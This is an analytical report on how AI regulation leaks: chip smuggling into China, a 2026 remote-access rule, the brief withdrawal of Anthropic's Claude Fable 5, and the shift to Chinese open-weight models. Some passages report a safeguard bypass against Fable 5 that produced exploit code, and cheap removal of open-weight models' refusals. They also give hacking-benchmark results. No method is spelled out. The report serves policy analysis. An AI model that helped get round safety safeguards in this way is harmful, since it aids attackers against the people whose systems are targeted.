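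Rented chips are probably less risky than smuggled ones, chip for chip, because the owner knows who the tenant is and can cut off access if the rules change. Once a chip is in China, the US can no longer do anything about it.

### From a smuggling estimate to a leakage rate

The leakage rate is the number of chips smuggled into China divided by the reduction in China's legal purchases caused by the controls. Calculating it requires both a count of smuggled chips and an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without controls.

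Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production, out of a world total of about 22 million. If China would have had 19% of that total without the controls, it would have held about 4.2 million. On that assumption, the controls reduced its legal supply by 3 million and smugglers replaced 660,000 of those, so the leakage rate is 22%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for both ends of Epoch AI's range.

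| China's share of the world total without controls | Loss through legal channels | Leakage if smuggling was 290,000 | Leakage if it was 660,000 | Leakage if it was 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 million | 29% | 66% | 160% |
| 13% | 1.7 million | 17% | 40% | 96% |
| 19% | 3.0 million | 10% | 22% | 54% |

China's assumed share matters about as much as the amount of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data center sales before the ban of October 2023 and about 13% in 2024, when Nvidia could sell it only a heavily downgraded chip. These are shares of revenue, not of computing power. China's share might also have fallen without any controls, because American companies have increased their spending on data centers so quickly. The 10% row covers that possibility.

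The table's 160% leakage figure is impossible, or nearly so, because it would mean that the controls increased China's total supply of chips. Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and without controls, anyone willing to pay that would have bought the same chips legally for less. China would therefore have had at least as many chips as it got from legal and illegal sources combined. If smuggling was as high as 1.6 million chips, China's share without controls would have been above 10%.

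The Center for AI Safety, an American group that campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that Chinese companies wanted 1.8 million H20 chips a year. They wanted the H20 largely because they could not legally buy anything better, so the estimate is weak evidence of what they would have bought in a free market.

If the 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside China, including smuggled ones, were 70% of what Chinese companies could use, the other 30%, rented abroad, would be about 800,000 more. Counting all of the rented chips as leakage raises the middle estimate from 22% to 49% in the 19% row and from 40% to 88% in the 13% row. The higher figures are overestimates, because not all the renting is due to the controls. ByteDance, for instance, would want some computing power outside China anyway, because it owns TikTok and has users all over the world. But some of the 1.2 million are Chinese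 chips that companies bought only because they could not get American ones, and counting those as leakage would raise the rate.

The leakage rate is harder to calculate after 2025 because Beijing has started to reject American chips. It withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, Kok and colleagues report, and Nvidia has stopped sending H200s to China even though it holds some US licenses. Legal purchases are therefore lower than American policy alone would make them. Attributing the whole shortfall to US controls would overstate the gross reduction they caused and understate the leakage rate.

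### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access, which took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

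According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Unless the buyer is American-owned, the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling.

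The rule turns many uncovered providers into covered ones. It applies based on the customer's nationality rather than the chip's location, much as a border carbon charge applies based on where steel is sold rather than where it is made. This is possible because data centers all over the world depend on American chips. A country that wanted to regulate foreign chatbots would rarely have similar leverage over their developers.

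Early evidence suggests that the rule is hurting Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next generation of its AI model could take longer to develop, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba said it might build fewer data centers than planned. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance, and at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia chips suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. Kok and colleagues report all this and quote an analyst who expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they will have to rent from larger Chinese rivals.

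The loan and the deliveries are better evidence than the statements because they involve actual decisions. But all this evidence dates from the first days of the rule, when companies were still working out what it meant. Chan (2026) notes in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba was still assessing the effects. In the same week, Alibaba reported that its cloud revenue had risen 53% in a year.

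American developers have tightened their own restrictions at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Washington and the American developers are jointly restricting methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. The evidence that the American developers' restrictions have raised costs is weaker than the evidence on chips. Resellers' prices would be one useful test. If the restrictions are working, access should become scarcer and resellers' discounts should shrink from the 94% to 98% that Lenhard found in June.

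### Controls that leak and still bind

CNAS concludes that smuggling has probably occurred on a scale that significantly undermines the controls. Gomes argues that DeepSeek R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite the export rules, shows that such restrictions cannot by themselves prevent capable models from emerging. The scientists' use of ChatGPT and the discounts on Claude also suggest that restrictions alone are not enough.

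There is also good evidence that the controls bind. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises it only to about 8%. The markup on smuggled chips also suggests that the controls bind, because buyers would not pay it if they could easily get chips some other way. However, CNAS cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the US, which would be unlikely during a severe shortage.

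The two readings are compatible. In the table's 19% row, China would have ended 2025 with 55% less computing power than it would have had without controls. The reduction is 35% in the 13% row and 15% in the 10% row. These figures use the median estimate of smuggling and exclude rented chips. Even with a leakage rate of 66%, the controls reduce China's computing power somewhat. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how much computing power China would have had without them, which nobody can observe.

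Chinese developers stayed close to the American frontier for two years with a small fraction of the chips, partly by learning from American models, and companies in other countries now use the Chinese models. If a developer can make up for missing chips with better methods or distillation, a 35% cut in computing power may reduce the capability that worries American officials by much less than 35%.

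The controls may also leak more over time, through the investment channel. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts think the new restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own faster. So far those chips fill little of the gap. The Hudson Institute, another American think tank, cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the US in 2026. SMIC, the country's top chipmaker, is running at 98% capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face a wait of more than a year for the latest chips.

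## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that run it. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, from every customer for 19 days. Italians had used VPNs to regain access to ChatGPT, but VPNs could not restore access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. Users had to switch to something else or stop. Companies that route requests to many models recorded traffic throughout, so this case has data that the Italian one lacks, though the data do not give a leakage rate.

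### The order and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that find and fix software vulnerabilities.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the US. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. By several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc, *US order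 to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

The government cited national security. It has not published the order, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how governments can halt AI systems, notes that the order's legal basis is unstated. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from Anthropic, whose *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

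Anthropic replied that the findings were not unusual, because less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. These models included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model from the previous year.

### Why the reply bears on the gross reduction

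This argument is only partly about leakage. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could download Kimi K2.7 and find the same flaws, but Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 are Anthropic's own models. The order bound only Anthropic, so a user who went back to Opus 4.8 had not left the covered provider. If that user could do just as much harm with Opus 4.8, the order did not reduce harm at Anthropic, even before counting leakage to other providers.

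Suppose people would have used Fable 5 for 100 risky tasks, each causing 1 unit of harm. Without it, they take 80 of the tasks to Opus 4.8 and 20 to other companies' models. If the substitutes all do as much harm per task as Fable 5, harm from Anthropic's models falls by 20 units and harm elsewhere rises by 20, so the risk leakage rate is 100% and the net reduction is zero. If the substitutes do a quarter as much harm per task, harm from Anthropic's models falls by 80 units and harm elsewhere rises by 5, so the leakage rate is about 6% and the net reduction is 75 units. Users move the same way in both cases, so even with perfect traffic data, no one could tell from that data alone whether the order reduced risk.

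The new safeguard blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The tighter safeguards may therefore have made little difference for this task.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its tests, which covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary on the episode by mtslive, accepts that this task was no sign of dangerous ability but points out that models of this class have their largest lead in long, multi-step attacks. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), British and American government testers found such a gap in July. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model than the one Anthropic tested, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest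 closed models succeeded in six or seven.

However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which Fable 5's customers could not do. mtslive argues that the safeguards should work best against these long attacks, because avoiding detection through dozens of steps is much harder than avoiding it in a single request. The reply is therefore probably right about the flaws that prompted the order. Whether it is also right about the most serious attacks depends on how well Fable 5's original safeguards would have stopped them, and three days of public use was too little time to find out.

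### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that lets customers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post by a single author, uses OpenRouter's public data to examine who gained from Fable 5's absence. It counts only the tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) in users' requests. The table adds two columns calculated from the post's figures: Anthropic's traffic in the weeks for which the post gives only its share, and the combined share of the five Chinese developers the post lists.

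| Week in June | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | Five Chinese developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 5.95 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 5.63 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to the post, GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens while the market grew.

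The zeros for GLM are wrong, because the post's daily figures show customers sending about 63 billion tokens a day to an older model, GLM-5.1, in early June. The row seems to include only its successor, GLM-5.2. With both models included, GLM's share rose from a little under 2% to about 7%. The combined share of the Chinese developers fell slightly between the second week and the fourth, so much of GLM's growth could have come from customers of DeepSeek or Tencent. The eight developers in the post account for 99.8% of traffic in the first week but only 95.2% in the last. Either other developers grew quickly, which the post does not mention, or the models were grouped inconsistently.

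Dividing GLM's gain by Anthropic's loss would not give a valid use leakage rate, even with clean data. Between the second week and the fourth, GLM gained about 1.9 trillion tokens a week and Anthropic lost 0.32 trillion. The result would be about 600%, but a use leakage rate cannot exceed 100% by definition.

GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order, and the daily figures suggest that customers moved because it arrived on OpenRouter. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM's traffic was about 50 billion tokens, less than usual. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 first appeared in the figures, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. Customers may have been looking for a replacement and found one on Tuesday, but a popular new model would also produce a surge like this without a withdrawal.

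Anthropic's loss is just as hard to estimate. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so there is no baseline for normal use. The release had increased Anthropic's traffic, partly because people were curious about the new model, and some of that curiosity would have faded. Any estimate of the loss for the last week of June therefore depends on what the analyst assumes would have happened without the order.

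| Assumption about Anthropic in the week of 23–29 June | Expected traffic (trillion tokens) | Shortfall (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Same traffic as the week before the release | 4.6 | −1.0 (a gain) |
| Same traffic as the week of the release | 5.95 | 0.3 |
| Same share as the week before the release | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Same share as the week of the release | 6.6 | 1.0 |

Customers who went from Fable 5 back to Opus 4.8 do not appear in these figures, because the post counts both models as Anthropic's traffic.

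OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service designed for switching between models, and two-thirds of their traffic already went to Chinese developers before the order. OpenRouter's data also exclude people who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps. That group was probably large, because Anthropic had included the model in paid subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, according to The Next Web.

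### Evidence from other sources

Vercel, an American software company, runs a similar routing service used mainly by businesses. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Anthropic handled 32% of the service's tokens in June, a far larger share than on OpenRouter. During the four days Fable 5 was available, Vercel's customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to the older Opus 4.8.

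Anthropic's share of customers' spending on Vercel fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, but it was also about 61% in April, so the fall is weak evidence that the order had an effect. Daily use of GLM-5.2 grew roughly fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month, from a very low start. The number of customers using it grew much faster than the number of tokens, which suggests that many were trying it out rather than moving their work to it. Open-weight models' share of tokens had also been rising for months, from 11% in April to 29% in June. Their growth continued after Fable 5 came back. In July, DeepSeek passed Google to become the second-largest developer by volume, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

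Both services report totals for each developer, so they cannot show where any particular customer went. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed individual people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to track 297 programmers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The unit of analysis is the pull request, a proposed change to a project's code.

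In those three days, 82.3% of the developers' Claude-assisted pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. People readily fell back on Anthropic's older model. The sample includes only work that carries a Claude line, so it would miss anyone who switched entirely to GLM-5.2. The 74.6% is therefore not the share of developers who stayed with Anthropic.

Hua also collected the same developers' other pull requests. The share with a Claude line fell from 16.5% in the release days to 6.7% during the suspension, the same as before Fable 5 came out. This looks more like developers returning to their earlier level of Claude use than abandoning Claude. But more than 90% of the pull requests had no such line, and Hua could not tell which tool, if any, had produced them.

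The developers don't seem to have lost much. They opened about as many pull requests during the suspension as before it. Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. If Opus 4.8 served them nearly as well, they had little reason to search for another provider. However, the merge rate could easily miss a benefit, because more than 90% of their pull requests were merged even without Fable 5, and in a sample that Hua checked, the developers had merged 95% themselves.

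After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the developers' Claude-assisted pull requests named it. One developer with a custom label produced more than a quarter of these pull requests, and leaving out that developer's unlabeled work raises the figure to about 37%. Hua mentions other possible reasons for the low figure, including a new limit on subscribers' use of Fable 5 and the release of another Claude model on 30 June. Even so, users do not all come straight back when a model returns.

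Some users probably moved to OpenAI. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times report from August 2026, attributes slower growth in Anthropic's revenue in June largely to the order, and says growth had since recovered. But customers who returned to the cheaper Opus 4.8 would have reduced Anthropic's revenue without leaving. The order did not cover OpenAI, but the US government had asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A move to OpenAI would therefore count as leakage from this order but not from American oversight of AI as a whole.

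### A comparison that would identify the effect

OpenRouter or Vercel could measure the effect much better from its own account records, by matching customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with others who had used Opus 4.8 just as heavily but never tried Fable 5. Both groups could try GLM-5.2, but only the Fable 5 users had lost a model.

Suppose the share of tokens going to other companies' models rose from 30% to 42% among the Fable 5 users and from 30% to 38% among the rest. The withdrawal would then account for about 4 points of the 12-point rise among Fable 5 users, and GLM-5.2 and everything else that month would account for the other 8. A before-and-after comparison of the Fable 5 users alone would attribute all 12 points to the withdrawal, three times its actual effect.

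Customers who try a new model in its first three days are probably also quick to try the next one, which would exaggerate the effect. Researchers could check this by comparing how the same two groups responded to earlier Chinese releases. They could also check whether the gap narrowed after 1 July, as it should have if the withdrawal caused it.

The comparison would still miss some switching. Customers who had never used Fable 5 also learned that the US government could remove a model overnight, and some may have switched as a precaution. If customers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines, their use of it would not appear in the records.

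Outsiders can already make a rougher comparison. Vercel's *Access and share AI Gateway leaderboard data* announces that anyone can download its daily figures for each model. The figures do not identify customers, but a researcher could use them to compare GLM-5.2's first weeks with those of similar models released when no American model had just been withdrawn.

### The response in Europe and Asia

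The order may have had a larger effect on governments and companies that had never used Fable 5. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) collected Asian reactions within four days of the order. Sung Kim, the founder of the AI company Upstage, called for South Korea to become as self-reliant as it could, and Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cybersecurity. Gordon also quotes a consultant who expected governments and companies to explore models from France, Canada and China.

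These are announcements and predictions, some from people who stand to gain. Upstage sells AI models, and Z.ai used the withdrawal to advertise its own. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, but the company had just released GLM-5.2, and a share price reflects what investors expect customers to do. Japan's idea would not have reduced its exposure, because the US government could restrict OpenAI's models in the same way.

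None of these accounts identifies a contract that a government or company signed because of the order. Vercel's figures come closest to showing purchases. About one in eight of its business customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, but the figures do not separate European and Asian customers from American ones or show when each began. Some public spending would have happened without the order. South Korea, for instance, already had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. A researcher would need to find a budget or tender that changed after 12 June to attribute a purchase to the order.

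Purchases on this scale take time, so their absence in the first months does not rule them out. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of GPS. The US could deny others the signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to fund its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They expect repeated restrictions on AI to push countries toward alternatives in the same way. This would be leakage through the investment channel, and it could continue long after the 19 days ended.

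However, building an alternative to Fable 5 would be harder than building one to GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced models, and they think few other countries could keep up with the cost of training. They recommend that most governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models in reserve. Most of the reserve models would be Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future releases too.

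## The spread of Chinese open-weight models among American and other businesses

American businesses were moving to Chinese open-weight models well before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, without any rule prompting the move. Most who explain the move say it saves money. A forecast of leakage has to use this trend as its baseline, because some customers who leave a closed provider after a new rule would have left anyway.

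### How much use has moved

Estimates of the Chinese share of AI use run from about 7% to two-thirds, mainly because they count different users.

The high figures come from OpenRouter, the routing service whose June traffic the previous section examined. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which Chinese open-weight models grew from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months of 2025. OpenRouter can count only its own customers' requests, so these shares do not measure global usage, despite the headline. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, five of OpenRouter's nine most popular models were Chinese by March 2026. Those five processed 7.4 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 3.5 trillion for the other four, which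 were American. The Chinese total had risen 57% from the week before, so a single week's ranking is a poor guide to lasting use.

The low figure comes from a count of website visits by RAND, an American research organization. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* found that American services received about 93% of visits in August 2025. The data cover only seven American and 13 Chinese services (Conversable Economist, 2026), so the Chinese share was about 7%. That share had risen from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, then fell by almost half. Visits to the American services kept rising during DeepSeek's surge, which suggests that many people tried DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT rather than instead of it.

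The visitors in RAND's data are mostly people who open a chatbot in a browser, while OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers whose software sends requests automatically. Neither source covers models that companies download and run themselves, but download counts show interest in them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the year to November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models that developers had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family. These counts don't measure use, however, because one downloaded copy may serve millions of customers or none.

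The 41% comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees also obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families to uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot AI, which became public only when an outside developer identified it. The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such use is.

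Airbnb's 80,000 daily interactions would add nothing to RAND's count of visits or OpenRouter's count of tokens, and perhaps only a few files to the download count. If a rule pushed more companies to do what Airbnb does, the usual public data would show use falling at closed providers with little or no rise elsewhere, and an analyst could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the use had stopped.

However, Airbnb's models run on servers in the US, so a rule for companies that deploy models would cover this use, while a rule for companies that develop them would not. Whether a customer who switches to Qwen leaves the covered market therefore depends on whom the rule binds, not just on where the model was developed.

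### Why customers switch

Flo Crivello runs Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI assistants. By mid-2026 Lindy was paying Anthropic more than it paid its two dozen or so employees. It switched to DeepSeek V4, and Crivello says the cost of running its models fell to a tenth. Li (2026) reports this in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, published in Beijing Review. The magazine is run by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the story, but Crivello had already told it to American public radio.

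Other customers give similar reasons. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to cut costs, according to ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). In the same article, Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, says more than 90% of users don't need Anthropic's best models, only "something good enough". The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, switched to Kimi K3 partly because it felt faster. Companies also like being able to customize open-weight models, according to the House investigation.

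Meinhold compares a "handful of cents" per million tokens of output with $30 to $50 for the American models. DeepSeek's best model at the time cost $3.48, so this overstates the difference for that model, though it may be right for smaller ones. The American models still cost about 9 to 14 times as much as DeepSeek's best, which is roughly the saving Lindy reported.

Most of that saving comes from giving up the most expensive class of model, so a customer could get much of it while staying with American providers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, using the developers' list prices as of May 2026 (CAISI, 2026).

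| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, which the provider has stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Whether DeepSeek or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends on the task. An AI agent that rereads the same files at every step might use 50 million tokens of repeated input, 1 million of new input and 1 million of output. That costs about $5.95 with DeepSeek and $9.00 with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarizing 10 million tokens of new documents in half a million tokens costs about $19 with DeepSeek and less than $10 with GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI found that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven sets of test problems, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

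A switch like Lindy's should not be attributed to regulation, even if it roughly coincides with a new rule. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) discusses the suspension of Fable 5 and offers Lindy, Coinbase and Shopify as examples, but all three companies were motivated by cost. A company that wanted to pay a tenth as much would have wanted to do so whether or not Fable 5 was available.

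A before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate a rule's effect when open-weight models were already spreading quickly. On Vercel's routing service, their share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, or about 9 points a month. Suppose a rule had taken effect at the end of June and the share had reached 50% two months later. A before-and-after comparison would put the rule's effect at 21 points. But if the share would have kept rising at 9 points a month without the rule, it would have reached 47%, and the rule's effect would be only 3 points. If the rise would have slowed to 6 points a month, the effect would be 9 points. The estimate depends mainly on a guess about what customers would have done without the rule, and a few months of data are too little to determine that.

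A customer who cites price may still have left a closed model because of a rule. If complying with a safety standard made the model 10% more expensive, some customers would leave because of the increase and describe the decision as purely commercial. The leakage estimate should include only the part of the price difference that the rule created.

The current prices of Chinese models may not last either. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidized computing, and that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If prices rise, customers may switch back, and an analyst who ignored the price increase would wrongly attribute their return to a new rule.

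### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla also arrived at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Also in May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a two-month gap, but CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private, and V4 did worse on several of these. GLM-5.2, released in June, narrowed the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier.

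The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. A later model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

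A gap in months only loosely measures what a user would lose. Epoch AI equates its average gap of four months with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models about eight months apart. The loss also varies by task, as CAISI's July results for three models show.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 91% | 96% |
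| High-school competition mathematics | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39% | 48% | 71% |
| Turning a known flaw into a working attack | 21% | 38% | 41% |

A user who switches from Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 gets almost equally good results on science questions but nearly a third fewer successes when rewriting programs. A rule can more easily drive users away when the performance gap for their tasks is small, so the share who leave depends on what they use the covered provider for.

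Suppose three customers each give 1,000 tasks a month to Opus 4.8, and each successful task is worth $5 to them. Switching to GLM-5.2 would save each customer $300 a month. A new rule then causes delays and refusals in Opus 4.8 that cost each customer $500 a month.

| Customer's work | Value lost by switching | Saving on price | Cost of the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | $0 | $300 | $500 | Leaves even without the rule |
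| Fixing bugs | $600 | $300 | $500 | Leaves because of the rule |
| Rewriting programs | $950 | $300 | $500 | Stays |

Only the bug fixer counts toward the exit share. If open-weight models closed half of each gap, the customer who rewrites programs would lose $475 by switching, and would now leave because of the rule. The bug fixer would lose $300 and save $300, so might leave before the rule arrived. A narrowing gap therefore moves some customers into the exit share and others out of it. Customers who have already left for a cheaper model can't leave again, but the rule doesn't make their use safer. Much the same was true of the half of American pornography viewing that already took place on sites that ignored age checks.

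The example leaves out the cost of switching. DoorDash told the House investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Switching to Chinese models probably takes about as long. This suggests lower switching costs than those inferred in the first section's study of financial markets, which were based on customers' willingness to keep paying for closed models. The two findings are compatible if most uses are easy to move and only a few valuable ones are hard to move.

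The gap also delays leakage. When a rule restricts something that only the best closed models can do, users have no open-weight alternative, so the use leakage rate starts near zero. It rises when open-weight models catch up, which takes four to nine months on these estimates. A forecast based on the rule's first few months would therefore underestimate later leakage.

### Do open-weight models do more harm per use?

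The risk ratio depends on how often a model helps with harmful requests and on how much damage that help can do. Government tests suggest that Chinese open-weight models help with such requests more often than American closed models but are less capable.

GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked for a working attack without stating such a purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI treats these results as a minimum for how much the model will help, since people who run it themselves can remove its safeguards. The House investigation cites a test of Z.ai's newest model in which removing the safeguards cost about $4,400 and lowered the refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

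The strongest evidence that weaker models do less damage comes from Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But it gained full control of a target in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated attack on a company network mentioned in the previous section, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models.

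Those comparisons make open-weight models look safer relative to closed ones than they are in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. For example, if a closed model with its safeguards on helps with 10% of harmful requests and causes 10 units of harm each time, it causes an average of 1 unit per request. If an open-weight model without safeguards helps with 95% but causes only 3 units each time, its average is 2.85. The risk ratio is then 2.85, even though the open-weight model causes less than a third as much harm each time it helps.

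If the closed provider had been careless and helped with half of the harmful requests, it would have caused 5 units of harm per request, and the risk ratio would be 0.57. Because the risk ratio compares the uncovered provider with the covered one before the rule took effect, leakage is likely to be less harmful when a rule forces a careless provider to install safeguards than when it tightens safeguards that already work well.

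The advantage of weaker models may also be brief. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also said the model was the most capable open-weight one yet for hacking.

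Tests can't show which models attackers choose. The House committees describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that a model behind the frontier was good enough for serious attacks, but not that a closed provider's safeguards drove the attacker to DeepSeek. Price, habit or the tool's default setting could also explain the choice.

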